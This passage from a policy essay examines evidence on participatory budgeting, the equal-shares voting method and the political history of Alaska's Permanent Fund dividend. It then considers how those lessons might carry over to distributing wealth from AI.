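The tax result complements Weigel's study in Congo, where a demand for tax brought people to public meetings. In Penza, the meetings seem to have made people more willing to pay tax. But Shkurko and Vukević's *Participatory Governance, à la Russe* describes how a rival form called "initiative budgeting" later prevailed in Russia, and how a method for redistributing power came to be used to preserve existing power.

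A larger trial took place in Elgeyo-Marakwet, a county in Kenya's Rift Valley. Touchton and Grillos (2026), in *Designing Local Democracy for Health*, gave 200 of the county's roughly 2,000 villages a health project worth about $1,000, such as latrines or water pipes. A lottery decided how each village's project would be chosen. In the first group, researchers picked the option that ranked highest in a household survey, without holding a meeting. In the second, residents heard a short presentation and voted by secret ballot. In the third, they discussed the options with a trained facilitator and then voted. In the other villages, officials decided as usual.

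| How the village chose | Infant deaths per 1,000 births, before and after | Thought the process fair | Average turnout at a later maintenance day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials decided | 14.4 → 13.5 | 44% | 28 |
| Household survey | 14.1 → 11.6 | 68% | 51 |
| Ballot | 15.3 → 10.3 | 84% | 74 |
| Discussion, then ballot | 14.9 → 9.6 | 91% | 87 |

The villages in the first row are a poor comparison for infant deaths because they did not get the extra health project. The other three groups did, and they chose broadly similar projects, so differences between them are more likely to come from how they chose. Touchton and Grillos infer that people who made the decision themselves took better care of the projects, and the turnout at the maintenance days supports this.

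The figures on deaths need more caution. Touchton and Grillos estimate that the programme prevented about 30 infant deaths in a year. They surveyed about 150 households in each village. If that was most of the village, the 200 villages together had perhaps 4,000 births a year, and the extra fall in mortality compared with elsewhere would amount to about 13 deaths. Each group would have had only about 20 infant deaths in a normal year, so chance events in a few families could explain much of the gap between them. The result on attendance at a maintenance day is firmer because it doesn't depend on such rare events.

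Discussion was also the most expensive method, at about $2,100 per village including the $1,000 project, compared with about $1,900 for a ballot and $1,700 for a survey.

### Forty-eight people or eight hundred

The Afghan ballots moved village projects away from the headman's house. Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, had earlier made a similar comparison in 49 Indonesian villages that were choosing projects to propose to the Kecamatan Development Program. A lottery assigned 17 villages to choose by ballot and 32 by the usual meeting. Every village made two proposals, one from the whole village and one from the women alone.

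On average, 48 people came to a meeting, most of them officials, neighbourhood heads and chosen representatives, while 807 people, or 79% of eligible voters, voted in the ballot villages. Yet the general proposals that won were almost the same in both groups of villages. Roads and bridges made up 59% of the winners in the ballot villages and 61% in the others.

Villagers were much happier with projects chosen by ballot. The share who said the project matched their wishes rose by 21 percentage points, the share who expected to benefit rose by 18 points, and the share who said they would contribute labour, money or food rose by 17 points. These gains remained when Olken compared people whose villages had chosen similar projects in similar places. Only women became clearly more satisfied with the women's proposal, on which only women could vote. Villagers did not think any better of the village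 head or the president, so a general good mood cannot explain the change.

Olken's team interviewed people before anything was built, and a committee for the wider area later funded only 12 of the 49 general proposals. The answers therefore show how people felt about having voted, which has some value because people may reasonably care about being asked. It also means a government could use a ballot to make people content with a decision it would have made anyway.

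The ballot did change the women's proposals. Winning projects were more often in poorer hamlets, but they were also closer to the types that village leaders preferred, such as roads. Olken thinks this happened because each hamlet had already drawn up its nominations at small meetings, which leaders may have dominated more in the poorer hamlets. A poor woman might then have had to choose between a road near her house and a water supply too far away to use.

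Leaders also steered the vote itself. One village head wanted a project for Hamlet Five, whose support he needed in the next election. He persuaded the people of Hamlet Four to vote for it by promising to later lobby the district government for a road for them.

Discussion leaders also influence what participants conclude, even about national spending. In 2004 the island state of São Tomé and Príncipe, which expected a windfall from offshore oil, held a national forum on how to spend it. Citizens met in groups around the country, and the organisers assigned discussion leaders to the groups at random. Macartan Humphreys, William Masters and Martin Sandbu used this random assignment to measure the leaders' influence in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (2006). On many questions, differences between leaders accounted for more than a third of the variation in the groups' conclusions.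 A government that presented those conclusions as the people's wishes would partly have been reporting the leaders' influence.

Better training may reduce this influence. The Kenyan facilitators had up to two weeks of training and worked from a standard script, but Touchton and Grillos report that local elites still dominated some discussions.

### One hundred voters and $100,000

A secret ballot limits the influence of chiefs and discussion leaders, but the result still depends on how the votes are counted. Suppose that 100 residents vote on how to spend $100,000. Sixty vote for both of two road repairs at $50,000 each, and the other 40 vote for a clinic at $40,000. Most cities fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out, so the 60 road voters would decide how the whole $100,000 is spent.

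The computer scientists Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron devised an alternative, the method of equal shares. It gives each voter an equal part of the budget, here $1,000, which can go only to projects that the voter supports. A project wins if its supporters have enough money left to pay for it together, and the count starts with the project that costs each supporter least.

- The first road costs its 60 supporters $50,000 ÷ 60 = $833 each.
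- Those 60 people now have $167 each, or $10,000 in total, which is too little for the second road.
- The clinic costs its 40 supporters $40,000 ÷ 40 = $1,000 each, which is exactly what they have.

The town gets one road and the clinic, and $10,000 is left over. Nobody has changed their vote.

The method protects a minority only if its members agree on a project and their combined shares can pay for it. If the clinic cost $41,000, its supporters would be $1,000 short. A common remedy is to raise everyone's share a little and count again. At $1,025 each, the clinic would win, and the total cost would be $91,000, still within the budget. But if the 40 had split evenly between two rival $40,000 clinics, each group would have only about half the money it needed. Raising the shares would then fund the second road well before either clinic, and the majority would again get everything.

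Supporters of the usual rule can reply that 60 people outnumber 40 and would get two roads they want. But majority rule makes most sense when a community can have only one winner, such as a mayor. A budget can be divided, so the majority can get something it wants without taking all of it.

The Polish town of Wieliczka, near Kraków, and the Swiss town of Aarau both used the method in 2023. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods*, by Evangelos Pournaras and co-authors, found that Aarau funded more projects than it would have under the usual rule, and that the winning projects were spread more widely across the town. This is partly because the usual rule ignores cost, so one popular but expensive project can use up money that could have funded several cheaper ones.

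### Does the habit spread?

Participatory budgeting might also teach people to use their power elsewhere. In *Testing the Participation Hypothesis* (2023), Johnson, Carlson and Reynolds matched participants in New York's process to the state's voting records and compared them with similar voters in districts that did not offer it. Participants were 8.4 percentage points more likely to vote in ordinary elections afterwards. The gains were larger among groups that often vote less, including young, poorer and Black residents.

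This is a careful comparison, but again there was no lottery. People who turn up to vote on a school playground may already be growing more interested in politics, which their earlier voting records would not show. People have nonetheless used the figure in political arguments. In 2023 voters in Cleveland, Ohio, narrowly rejected Issue 38, which would have given residents control of a sum equal to about 2% of the city's general fund. Signal Cleveland's *Issue 38 debaters used the same study to prove points* describes how both sides in a debate cited the New York study.

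Evidence from Prague covers whole districts, not just the people who chose to take part. Local turnout rose 3 percentage points more in districts that introduced participatory budgeting than in those that didn't, according to *How Participatory Budgeting Can Strengthen Civil Society & Political Participation*. This is surprisingly large, because if one voter in ten took part and each became 8.4 points more likely to vote, district turnout would rise by less than 1 point. Either participatory budgeting also affected people who did not take part, or the districts that adopted it differed from the others in some other way.

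Wu and colleagues tested the same idea in Chengdu, a Chinese city of more than 20 million people. In 2021, communities chosen by lottery started participatory budgeting about six months before others. Residents could propose projects, discuss them and vote, either in person or through a phone app. Local organisers estimated that at least a fifth of eligible residents used the app. Interviewers then surveyed 7,851 people in 39 communities.

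People in the early communities were more likely to say they had voted in neighbourhood committee elections (by 7 points), volunteered (12 points), expressed their views through the media (6 points) or joined an authorised march (2 points). They were no more likely to petition the authorities, and the share who took their views to officials did not clearly rise. The rise was generally largest for the activities that Chinese people consider safest. Residents of the early communities wanted slightly more improvement from the central government, but they were also slightly more satisfied with the country's policies.

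Wu and colleagues suggest that the wish for improvement could lead people to hold the government to account. The rise in people speaking through the media, which Chinese people rate as riskier than most of the other activities, gives this some support. But the largest gains were in giving time and money to public causes, which a Chengdu official might find reassuring. The survey also relied on self-reports, and people whom the government had just consulted may have been keener to look like good citizens. Casey found no such carry-over from village grant programmes, where researchers in several studies observed what people did instead of asking them.

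### A small part of the budget

In Porto Alegre's best years, residents had a say over new investment worth up to about a fifth of the city's spending, and few places since have come close. Paris set aside 5% of its investment budget from 2014, and Polish law requires the larger cities to set aside at least 0.5% of their spending. New York's 33 districts together put up about $33 million when the city's annual budget was around $93 billion, or roughly 35 cents in every $1,000.

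A small sum also limits what residents can choose. *Does participatory budgeting alter public spending*, published by bpb, the German government's civic education agency, notes that a limit of about $1 million a district pushes New Yorkers towards small projects. On one reading, council members are using the procedure to spread favours more widely. The money also does not move from rich districts to poor ones, whereas Porto Alegre's formula was meant to ensure that it did.

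In New York's districts, residents do seem to choose differently from their council members. Shybalkina and Bifulco (2019), in *Does Participatory Budgeting Change the Share of Public Funding*, found that districts increased funding for their second-poorest group of neighbourhoods after they adopted participatory budgeting, compared with districts that adopted it later. In another article for bpb, Hagelskamp and Schleifer argue that participatory budgeting shifted spending priorities, and their research links it to more money for schools, street safety and public housing.

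Participatory budgeting voters in New York City include many people left out of regular elections. OIDP's *A Research and Evaluation Report on Participatory Budgeting in New York City* found that nearly 60% of voters were people of colour, 30% had household incomes of $25,000 or less, and 28% were born abroad. Nearly a quarter faced some barrier to voting in regular elections. *Re-Engaging the Disenfranchised* (2016) opens with Corin Mills, a participant who had dropped out of high school and spent a short time in jail before he became involved.

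Few residents take part, however. Participation roughly tripled in one year, but only to just over 50,000 in a city of more than 8 million people, where about half of the districts took part. Reminders can help. In *A Get Out The Vote (GOTV) Experiment*, Peixoto, Sjoberg and Mellon sent emails and text messages to randomly chosen people before a state-wide budget vote in Brazil, and turnout rose. But turnout may also depend on the stakes, and few people will spend an evening helping allocate 35 cents in every $1,000.

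In 2018, New Yorkers voted to expand participatory budgeting by amending the city's charter to create a citywide process. Its first full round, The People's Money, had about $5 million, or roughly 60 cents per resident. *Towards a "PB+"*, a paper addressed to the team of Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in 2026, quotes the team's view that the city has "good structures" but "limited resources".

### Why Brazilian mayors gave it up

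In Brazil, by contrast, many cities have abandoned participatory budgeting. *Why has Participatory Budgeting Declined in Brazil?* attributes this to new laws that left mayors with less money to spend as they chose. Brazilian municipalities must spend at least 25% of their tax revenue on education and, under rules introduced in 2000, at least 15% on health. Another law from 2000 limits their borrowing and their spending on staff. Each rule has a good purpose, but together they shrank the part of the budget that mayors could let residents decide. A mayor who asks residents to choose a project, such as a sewer, and then cannot pay for it will probably lose votes.

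The legal minimum for health spending also does some of what the assemblies had chosen to do. Gonçalves found that residents used their influence to move money into health and sanitation. A poor family might prefer a guaranteed share of the budget for clinics to the chance of winning a clinic at a meeting, though the guarantee gives the family no say in where clinics are built.

Politics also mattered. The Workers' Party lost the mayor's office in Porto Alegre in the 2004 election, after 16 years. Later mayors kept the assemblies but gave them less money and attention, and the city suspended them in 2017. Porto Alegre had never written the procedure into law, partly because its supporters wanted residents to be free to change the rules themselves. This meant a mayor who lost interest could end it by not calling the next meeting. A Polish mayor cannot do that, but can still offer residents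 only the legal minimum of 0.5%.

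## Can a dividend be made to last?

A cash dividend should be harder to end than Porto Alegre's budget meetings were, because people notice at once when their payments shrink. Alaska has run the longest test of this, paying most of its residents an equal yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982. A governor halved the dividend in 2016.

### Alaska's formula

Alaskans created the Permanent Fund in 1976 by voting to amend the state constitution. At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and lease payments go into the fund's principal, which the state may invest but not spend. The state may spend the investment income, which it keeps in a separate account called the earnings reserve. Proponents of a dividend hoped it would give Alaskans a personal interest in the fund, according to Newsday (2025).

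The legislature first planned larger payments for people who had lived in Alaska longer. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that plan as unequal treatment, and the first equal cheques, for $1,000, went out on 14 June 1982, according to the Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline*. The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) describes the formula that the legislature adopted:

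dividend = ½ × 21% × (the fund's net income over five years) ÷ (number of recipients)

Residents were to get about half of the fund's average annual income, since 21% of five years' income is slightly more than one average year's. If the fund earned $15 billion over five years, the state would pay out ½ × 0.21 × $15 billion = $1.575 billion, or $2,500 to each of 630,000 recipients.

The legislature followed the formula for more than three decades. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could, after paying dividends, use some of the fund's earnings to help balance the budget, and 83% said no.

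### A veto and a lawsuit

Then oil prices collapsed. In May 2016 the legislature approved about $1.362 billion for dividends, and in June Governor Bill Walker vetoed part of it, leaving $695.65 million. Each recipient got $1,022, about half of what the formula would have paid. Overriding the veto required a three-quarters majority, and legislators met in July but did not hold an override vote. Walker told the Associated Press (2017) that the veto was "by far" his most difficult decision as governor, and that without it there might be no future dividends.

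Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the legislature commit the fund's income to dividends in advance, so the yearly transfer was automatic and no governor could veto it. The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed. The state's constitution generally forbids lawmakers to reserve revenue for a particular purpose, because its framers wanted elected officials to decide on spending each year. The 1976 amendment made an exception for money deposited in the fund, but the justices found nothing in the ballot summary or the campaign to suggest that voters had also meant to exempt withdrawals. They ruled that without another amendment, the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

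Thirty-four years of payments had therefore given recipients no right to the money. The formula is still in the law, but nobody has to follow it.

In 2018 the state began drawing 5% of the fund's value each year to pay for both dividends and public services. Walker promised in *SB 26 a step forward for Alaskans' future* that the law would close 80% of the deficit while "guaranteeing sustainable annual dividends". But the law did not set the dividend's share of the draw, and the legislature has argued about it every year since. The Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments* lists payments of about $1,600 in 2018 and 2019, $992 in 2020, $3,284 in 2022 and $1,312 in 2023. In 2022 oil prices were high and the governor was up for re-election.

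Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend (PFD) was $1,000 in 2025, the lowest ever after inflation according to Sorrell's *Alaska Legislature Adjourns After Passing Tight Budget And $1,000 PFD* (2025). The first dividend was also $1,000, but it would be worth about $3,300 in 2025 money. The latest payment is $1,200, including $200 of energy relief, according to the Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

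### Dividends or schools

Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax, and the yearly draw from the fund has become the state's main source of money. By 2026 the fund had grown to $91.9 billion and sent the state $3.8 billion, about two-thirds of the revenue that lawmakers can spend freely (Alaska News, *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state*, 2026). A larger dividend therefore usually means less money for schools, roads and ferries.

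Mike Dunleavy, who succeeded Walker, had promised full dividends. In 2019 he vetoed about $444 million of other spending, including $130 million for the state university. Opponents then tried to recall him but never collected enough signatures, and he won a second term in 2022. But he could not get the legislature to pay full dividends. In 2025 he proposed about $3,900 a person, which would have used more than half of the state's main rainy-day fund, according to KYUK (2025). Lawmakers settled on $1,000, and in the same session they overrode his veto of a $700 increase in yearly funding per pupil.

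The same thing happened in 2026. Dunleavy asked for a dividend of about $3,800 a person, which would have left a deficit of $1.5 billion. Lawmakers agreed on a $1,200 dividend and up to $144 million in one-off money for schools, much of it dependent on the price of oil, according to KTOO's *Lawmakers land on $1,200 payout, as they negotiate AKLNG bill* (2026). In September schools were due to receive $115 million, according to Smith's *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus* (2026).

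Cutting dividends to pay for schools takes the same sum from a rich Alaskan as from a poor one. Keithley (2026), in *Who pays for increased school spending*, calculates that raising $342.6 million this way would cost a household with four recipients $2,200. Keithley campaigns for the dividend, but his arithmetic is right, since the cut comes to about $550 for each of some 620,000 recipients. That is a lot of money for some families. One mother told a reporter that her cheque and her two sons' would cover a $2,600 bill (Fortune, 2025). Whether such a family gains more from better schools than it loses depends on its children's ages and on how well the schools spend the money.

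### Payments that shrank or stopped

Iran's government let inflation erode a universal payment without ever voting to cut it. In December 2010 it sharply raised the prices of subsidised fuel and bread, and began giving households 455,000 rials a month for each member, then worth about $45. The economists Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei estimate that this was 29% of the median household's income. The government kept the payment at 455,000 rials until 2022. By 2019, sanctions and money creation had raised prices about fivefold, so the payment bought only about a fifth as much as it had in 2010.

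When the government invited better-off Iranians to give up their payments in 2014, more than 70 million people signed up to keep them. Staying on the list did not protect the payments from inflation. Alaska's formula bases the dividend on investment income, which tends to rise with prices, so it would have avoided this problem if lawmakers had followed it.

Ontario's basic income pilot ended more abruptly. In 2017 the Canadian province's Liberal government promised three years of payments to about 4,000 people on low incomes. The Progressive Conservatives, who had said they would let the pilot finish, won the election in June 2018 and cancelled it the next month. The last payments went out in March 2019. Recipients asked a court to reverse the decision, but it ruled that the government was free to stop the funding. In 2024 another judge allowed a class action for breach of contract to proceed.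 Damages might compensate people who enrolled in college or signed a lease because they trusted the promise, but the money would arrive years after their fees and rent were due.

Foreign aid can stop even faster. On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in American development aid. On 10 March his secretary of state announced that the government had cancelled 83% of USAID's programmes, and USAID closed as a separate agency on 1 July. Congress had already approved the money. Contractors sued and won payment for finished work, but in September the Supreme Court let the government withhold about $4 billion in other aid. Few of the people abroad who had relied on the clinics and food could hope to sue. Congress kept funding some aid, but this did little for patients whose clinics had closed in February.

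### Norway spends the money on services

Norway does not send its citizens cheques, so it avoids an annual fight over them. Its oil fund helps pay for the national budget, and Trammell and Ho therefore place it closer to "universal basic services", in which the state provides what people need free of charge. Since 2001 governments have aimed to spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. They put that return at 4% of the fund's value a year, and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017.

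Parliament can depart from this guideline by an ordinary vote, and it spent more than the guideline allows during the pandemic. The guideline has lasted mainly because the large parties agree on it. Norwegians also pay high taxes, so they have a reason to watch the whole budget.

Norway's approach gives people less control over their share. A Norwegian who would rather spend hers on a fishing boat than a new hospital can't do so. Politicians can also cut a service gradually, and a longer wait for an operation is harder to notice than a halved cheque.

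### What each safeguard can stop

| Safeguard | Who could undo it, and how | Cost in flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional clause | In Alaska, two-thirds of each house and then a majority of voters | Lawmakers cannot quickly cut payments in a crisis |
| Formula in ordinary law | Lawmakers, by ignoring or changing it, or a governor with a veto | Small, because lawmakers can depart from it |
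| Personal shares that people cannot sell | Lawmakers, by taxing the income or changing the rules | Owners cannot raise cash in an emergency |
| Personal shares that people can sell | The owners, by selling | Small for owners, but the state would have to buy the shares back |
| Voting shares | Company directors or lawmakers, by creating new shares that outvote them | Big decisions take longer |
| Independent trustees | Whoever appoints them, by choosing loyal replacements | Voters find it harder to redirect the money |

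A constitutional clause is the strongest of these against an ordinary government, but a lot depends on its wording. A committee of Alaskan legislators recommended in 2021 that the state work towards giving half of the fund's yearly draw to dividends. Half of the latest draw would be $1.9 billion, or about $3,000 a person. Meda DeWitt, a candidate for governor in 2026, also proposed an even split, but only after deducting operating costs and money to protect the fund against inflation. She expected a dividend of between $1,300 and $1,800. A future legislature could keep a promise of "half" and still reduce the dividend by deducting more first.

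The clause might also leave the formula to ordinary law. Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, a former Democratic legislator whom Alaskans elected governor in November 2026, sponsored an amendment whose 2022 draft would have obliged the legislature to pay whatever amount the formula in the law produced. A governor acting alone could no longer have halved the payment, but lawmakers could still have changed the formula. Dunleavy's 2026 plan would have put a revised formula in the constitution, according to the Alaska Governor's Office.

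Kreiss-Tomkins now wants to merge the fund's two accounts. Keithley (2026), in *The fiscal amendment*, objects that in years of poor earnings this would let the state draw on money that the constitution now protects. He would accept the merger only with a guaranteed dividend and a tighter spending limit. Supporters can point out that a simple majority of legislators, with the governor's agreement, can already spend the whole earnings reserve, leaving nothing for dividends until the fund earns more.

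Trustees are better at protecting a fund from bad investments and theft than at protecting the payments it makes to residents. Alaska's fund has six trustees, all appointed by the governor, who decide how to invest the money but not how much of it residents get. In December 2021 they dismissed the fund's executive director, Angela Rodell, who had warned against drawing more than the 5% limit. She called the dismissal political retaliation, which the trustees denied. Longer terms and appointments by several bodies would make trustees harder to pressure, but would also make it harder for voters to remove trustees who ignored them.

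Shares in people's own names are harder for a government to take back, since courts in many countries require compensation when the state seizes property. Owners with voting rights could also oppose directors who stopped paying dividends. But people cannot live on shares that pay nothing, and a tax on the income could have the same effect as cutting the dividend.

### Should people be able to sell?

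People who can sell their stake can get a lump sum when they most need one. In the first two years of the Kenyan trial, lump sums helped people expand their businesses at least as much as monthly payments promised for twelve years. Someone who is seriously ill or wants to emigrate may also reasonably prefer money now, and a state that bans selling assumes it knows better than they do.

Kelsey Piper, the journalist on GiveDirectly's panel, worried that if an AI company gave everyone a claim on its possible future revenue, most people would not know what the claim was worth, and somebody could buy up the claims for $5 each. Russia came close to this in 1992, when the government gave almost every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. The vouchers traded for roughly $4 to $20. Many people sold them immediately, often to buy food, and managers and investors built up large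 holdings cheaply.

A rule against selling has to cover loans too, or people could pledge their future payments to a lender and end up with nothing. Trammell and Ho note that US law already bars people from borrowing against their Social Security pensions.

Alaska has its own example of shares that people cannot sell. In 1971 Congress settled Native land claims by transferring 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion to new corporations owned by Alaska Natives. Each person who enrolled generally received 100 shares in a regional corporation, with votes for its board. Congress banned sales of the shares for 20 years, and as the deadline approached, many Alaska Natives feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and with them the land. In 1987 Congress extended the ban indefinitely but let each corporation's shareholders vote to end it, and the regional corporations have kept it.

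Letting the owners vote on whether shares can be sold seems better than either banning sales permanently or allowing them freely. It protects people from buyers who approach them when they are short of money, and the owners can still change the rule together. But it doesn't help a shareholder who needs money now. The original law gave no shares to children born after 1971, and some corporations have since voted to include them, which spreads the same wealth among more people.

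In 2026 Walker, running for governor again, proposed letting Alaskans sell their dividend back to the state. Everyone eligible would get $10,000, and the programme would then end (Stone 2026, *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program*). Walker would send the legislature a bill if a majority of the next year's dividend applicants agreed.

At a 5% return, $1,000 a year forever is worth $20,000, so the $10,000 offer was good only for people who expected to leave or thought that politicians would keep cutting the dividend. The Wrangell Sentinel editorial *Walker's $10K final PFD a plausible political proposal* put the cost at almost $6.5 billion and objected that the money would go to whoever lived in Alaska that year. Residents who moved away the next year would keep it, and children born later would get nothing.

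### Does a dividend create its own defenders?

The claim holds for the dividend's existence. In *Governor's race survey* (Herz, 2026), nine candidates said they would spend between $620 million and $2.4 billion on it, and none proposed to abolish it. The fund has also kept its protected principal for half a century, although Norway has protected its fund without paying a dividend.

The record on the dividend's size is much worse. Walker, who had halved the dividend with a veto, did not win a second term, and the Wrangell Sentinel blames the veto. It was probably one reason, but he was also running against a Republican and a Democrat, and he withdrew weeks before the 2018 election after his lieutenant governor resigned over inappropriate remarks. Alaskans then elected Dunleavy twice and still did not get the dividends he had promised.

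Polling helps to explain this. Katz-Brown's *Oil Taxes, Rural Subsistence, Public School Funding* reports a March 2025 survey of 1,008 likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation. Opponents of a dividend of $1,000 or less outnumbered supporters by 23 points, but opponents of an income tax outnumbered supporters by 37, and only 30% wanted to draw on the state's savings. Higher taxes on oil companies were the only option with majority support. Lawmakers couldn't agree on those taxes and settled on a low dividend, which voters disliked less than an income tax.

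Alaskans' support for the dividend also depends on what it competes with. Asked how the state should use an extra $100 million, 54% chose schools and 38% chose the dividend. Yet in a 2024 poll for Dunleavy, only 23% supported using the dividend to increase school funding (Alaska Governor's Office, 2024). The Alaska Current's *Dunleavy's poll draws scrutiny* (2024) describes criticism that this poll asked leading questions and reached too few young people and public school parents, so support may have been higher. Both results can still be right, because people may care more about keeping money they already expect than about getting an increase. That preference would protect a dividend best while it is still growing.

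Most people may not want a fixed share, either. In a poll reported by The Cordova Times, 54% of respondents opposed Dunleavy's proposal to give half of the fund's draw to dividends.

The 2026 election was not a clean test of the candidates' dividend proposals. Walker was not among the leaders in the August primary (Stone 2026, *Kreiss-Tomkins, Begich, Wilson and Bronson lead in governor primary results*). It is hard to read his loss as a verdict on the buyout, because days earlier Stone had reported that he wanted to pay a dividend (2026, *Former Alaska Gov. Bill Walker wants to boost development, stabilize finances*). Kreiss-Tomkins, who had proposed $1,500, won in November with 50.8% of the vote. Dave Bronson, who would have started from the full formula, got 13.6% (Bickerton 2026, *Democrat wins Alaska governor race without ranked-choice runoff*). But Democrats did well across the country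 that day, and three Republicans divided their party's vote.

Kreiss-Tomkins has said that he would consider a constitutional dividend as part of a wider deal that also brought in new revenue. He has no vote on an amendment, which would need the support of 27 of the 40 representatives and 14 of the 20 senators, and then a majority of the voters, most of whom receive the dividend.

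## How far do these lessons carry over to AI wealth?

Alaska's dividend is the longest test of sharing wealth in a rich democracy, but it has never involved Alaskans running anything together. Most of the evidence on shared decisions comes from poor villages. The best evidence on cash comes from rural Kenya and from 1,000 Americans who received payments for three years. An AI dividend would differ from these programmes in its size, how many people shared it, who paid it and how long it lasted. If the forecasts are right, it would also come when most people's work was no longer needed. Because of these differences, the earlier results look too pessimistic in some ways and too optimistic in others.

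### How large is $1,000?

Village grants averaged about $5 a person a year, so a $1,000 dividend would be 200 times as large. As a share of output per person, though, the two are similar. In Sierra Leone, the GoBifo grant came to about $4.45 a year for each resident, or about 1.4% of output per person, which was $322 by Casey's figures. The share was between 0.5% and 1.1% in the Philippines, Sudan and the first phase in Congo. American output per person is now about $90,000, so $1,000 is 1.1% of it. The shares for the grants are rough, because Casey's output figures are for 2005 and the grants came later.

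The cash trials paid far more relative to income than a $1,000 dividend would. In Siaya, Kenya, the payments exceeded 15% of the local economy in the peak year, and the American trial raised household income by 40%. The dividend would be closer in relative size to a village grant, so it is unlikely to set many people up in business or let them refuse bad jobs. Paying every American the $1,000 a month that the American trial's recipients got would cost about $4 trillion a year, which is 5% of a fund worth $82 trillion. An equal payment would matter much more to poor families than to the average household, though. With a $1,000 dividend per person, a family of four living on $30,000 would get $4,000, or 13% more.

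### From a village to a country

Villages can decide many things alone because a well or a latrine hardly affects anybody outside. A data centre or a new AI system affects people far away. The village results therefore apply to money that a town spends on itself, but we can learn little from them about how a national fund should vote its shares.

Size also makes participation harder. GoBifo achieved less in larger villages, and its average village had only 300 people. But a country has newspapers, rival parties and courts, which a village with a hereditary chief lacks. Bardhan and Mookherjee's model suggests that whether these institutions reduce capture depends on how unequal the country is and how much poor voters know.

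Audits seem to work above village level, though perhaps less strongly. Brazil's national government draws lots to decide which municipalities' use of federal money it will inspect. Avis, Ferraz and Finan, in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made legal action 20% more likely. In Java, Olken found that audits cut missing spending by about 30% when villages knew they were coming. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Brazilian one measures the effect of a past audit rather than an expected one, but it is probably the better guide for a town government.

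Running many local funds at once is possible. The United States would need 34,000 of them if every 10,000 people shared one. Casey reports that Afghanistan's programme paid for some 90,000 projects in 35,000 communities during a war. Casey also describes an Indonesian experiment covering 3,000 villages, in which those that received block grants for health and schooling had made substantial progress on all 12 of the programme's measures after 30 months.

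The effects of the money in a rich country are harder to predict. Casey points out that projects might go more smoothly in places without war or extreme poverty, but that extra infrastructure may be worth less to people who already have roads and clean water. An Indonesian grant roughly doubled local government spending. American local governments already spend several thousand dollars a person each year, including on schools, so an extra $100 would be much less noticeable.

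### Who pays, and for how long

Unlike an aid agency, a government has to win elections among the people it pays, so it may gain by paying its supporters first, or everybody just before polling day. Fixed rules about who gets how much would therefore matter more for an AI dividend than they did for most of the trials. A government also has advantages over a donor such as the World Bank, because it can prosecute theft and voters can remove it.

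A company would be the least accountable payer of the three. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a Centre for the Governance of AI report, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) note that giving profits away may conflict with directors' duty to shareholders. They think companies would be more likely to keep promises to share profits if those promises were legally binding from the start. Their example is OpenAI, which originally capped investors' returns and directed anything above the cap to a non-profit. At the time of the report, OpenAI was reportedly planning to drop the cap to attract investors, and it has since done so.

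Zuckerman warns that a government that relies on AI dividends may regulate AI companies less strictly. The same concern applies to recipients, since a voter whose payment rises with a company's profits has a reason to oppose safety rules that would reduce those profits. The village grants and cash trials didn't create this conflict, because recipients' payments didn't depend on how the donor earned its money.

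Shared decision-making may work better with AI wealth than with short-term grants, because the payments could continue for longer. If Casey is right that villagers dropped the new procedures because the grants had ended, a fund that paid towns every year would give people a reason to keep using them. Residents would also learn how much money to expect, which few people in GoBifo villages ever did.

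But a permanent payer can also threaten to stop paying. The threat would grow stronger as people gave up work and came to rely on the money.

### If nobody needs your work

Every trial took place where employers still needed workers. This matters most for the findings about power, such as the rise in wages in the Kenyan villages. The results on clientelism may carry over better, since a family that can feed itself needs a mayor's favours less, whether or not anyone wants to hire its members. But the family would still depend on whoever sent the payment.

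People left without paid work by automation would give up less by attending meetings to make decisions together. They might also value a role in running something, though some would surely still prefer to stay at home.

Residents would probably contribute less to the building work than they did in Sierra Leone. If robots built the community centre, residents would be spared the labour, but the project would no longer need their cooperation. A town council with digging machines would have less reason to listen to residents than a village committee that has to persuade its neighbours to dig, so residents would have to rely more on voting to influence decisions.

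### People in countries without AI companies

The $1,000 that Sanders proposes would go to people in America, but most of the world's poor live in countries with no leading AI company to tax. Dennis and colleagues describe three ways of sharing the benefits with them: giving them the chips, data and skills to build AI, access to finished systems, or money. Money is the most flexible, because people can spend it on AI or on something they need more.

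A small share of AI wealth would give the world's poorest people about as much per person as the average village grant did. If a $7 trillion fund paid out 5% a year and sent 1% of the payout abroad, that would be $3.5 billion, or roughly $5 for each of the nearly 700 million people whom Dennis and colleagues count as living in extreme poverty. The evidence on how people would use the money is also better for this group than for Americans, because the trials took place in some of the countries where they live.

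The weak point in sharing AI wealth between countries is that the money might not keep coming. Governments have long had a target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, but only five of 31 rich countries exceeded it in 2023. Dennis and colleagues add that no court can readily enforce a promise of this kind between countries. They consider a global fund that would hold shares in AI companies and pay dividends abroad. Donors would not have to decide each year whether to give, but someone would still have to give the fund its shares.

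Recipient countries could also lose some of their independence. A country that ran its schools and hospitals on foreign AI would find it hard to refuse a demand from the government that could switch the service off. Dennis and colleagues worry about this kind of coercion, and a large yearly payment could be used in the same way. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect sharing to strengthen the United States and China, as each uses it to win allies. They also cite earlier disappointments, such as poorer countries supplying genetic material for medical research but usually not receiving a fair share of the resulting products.

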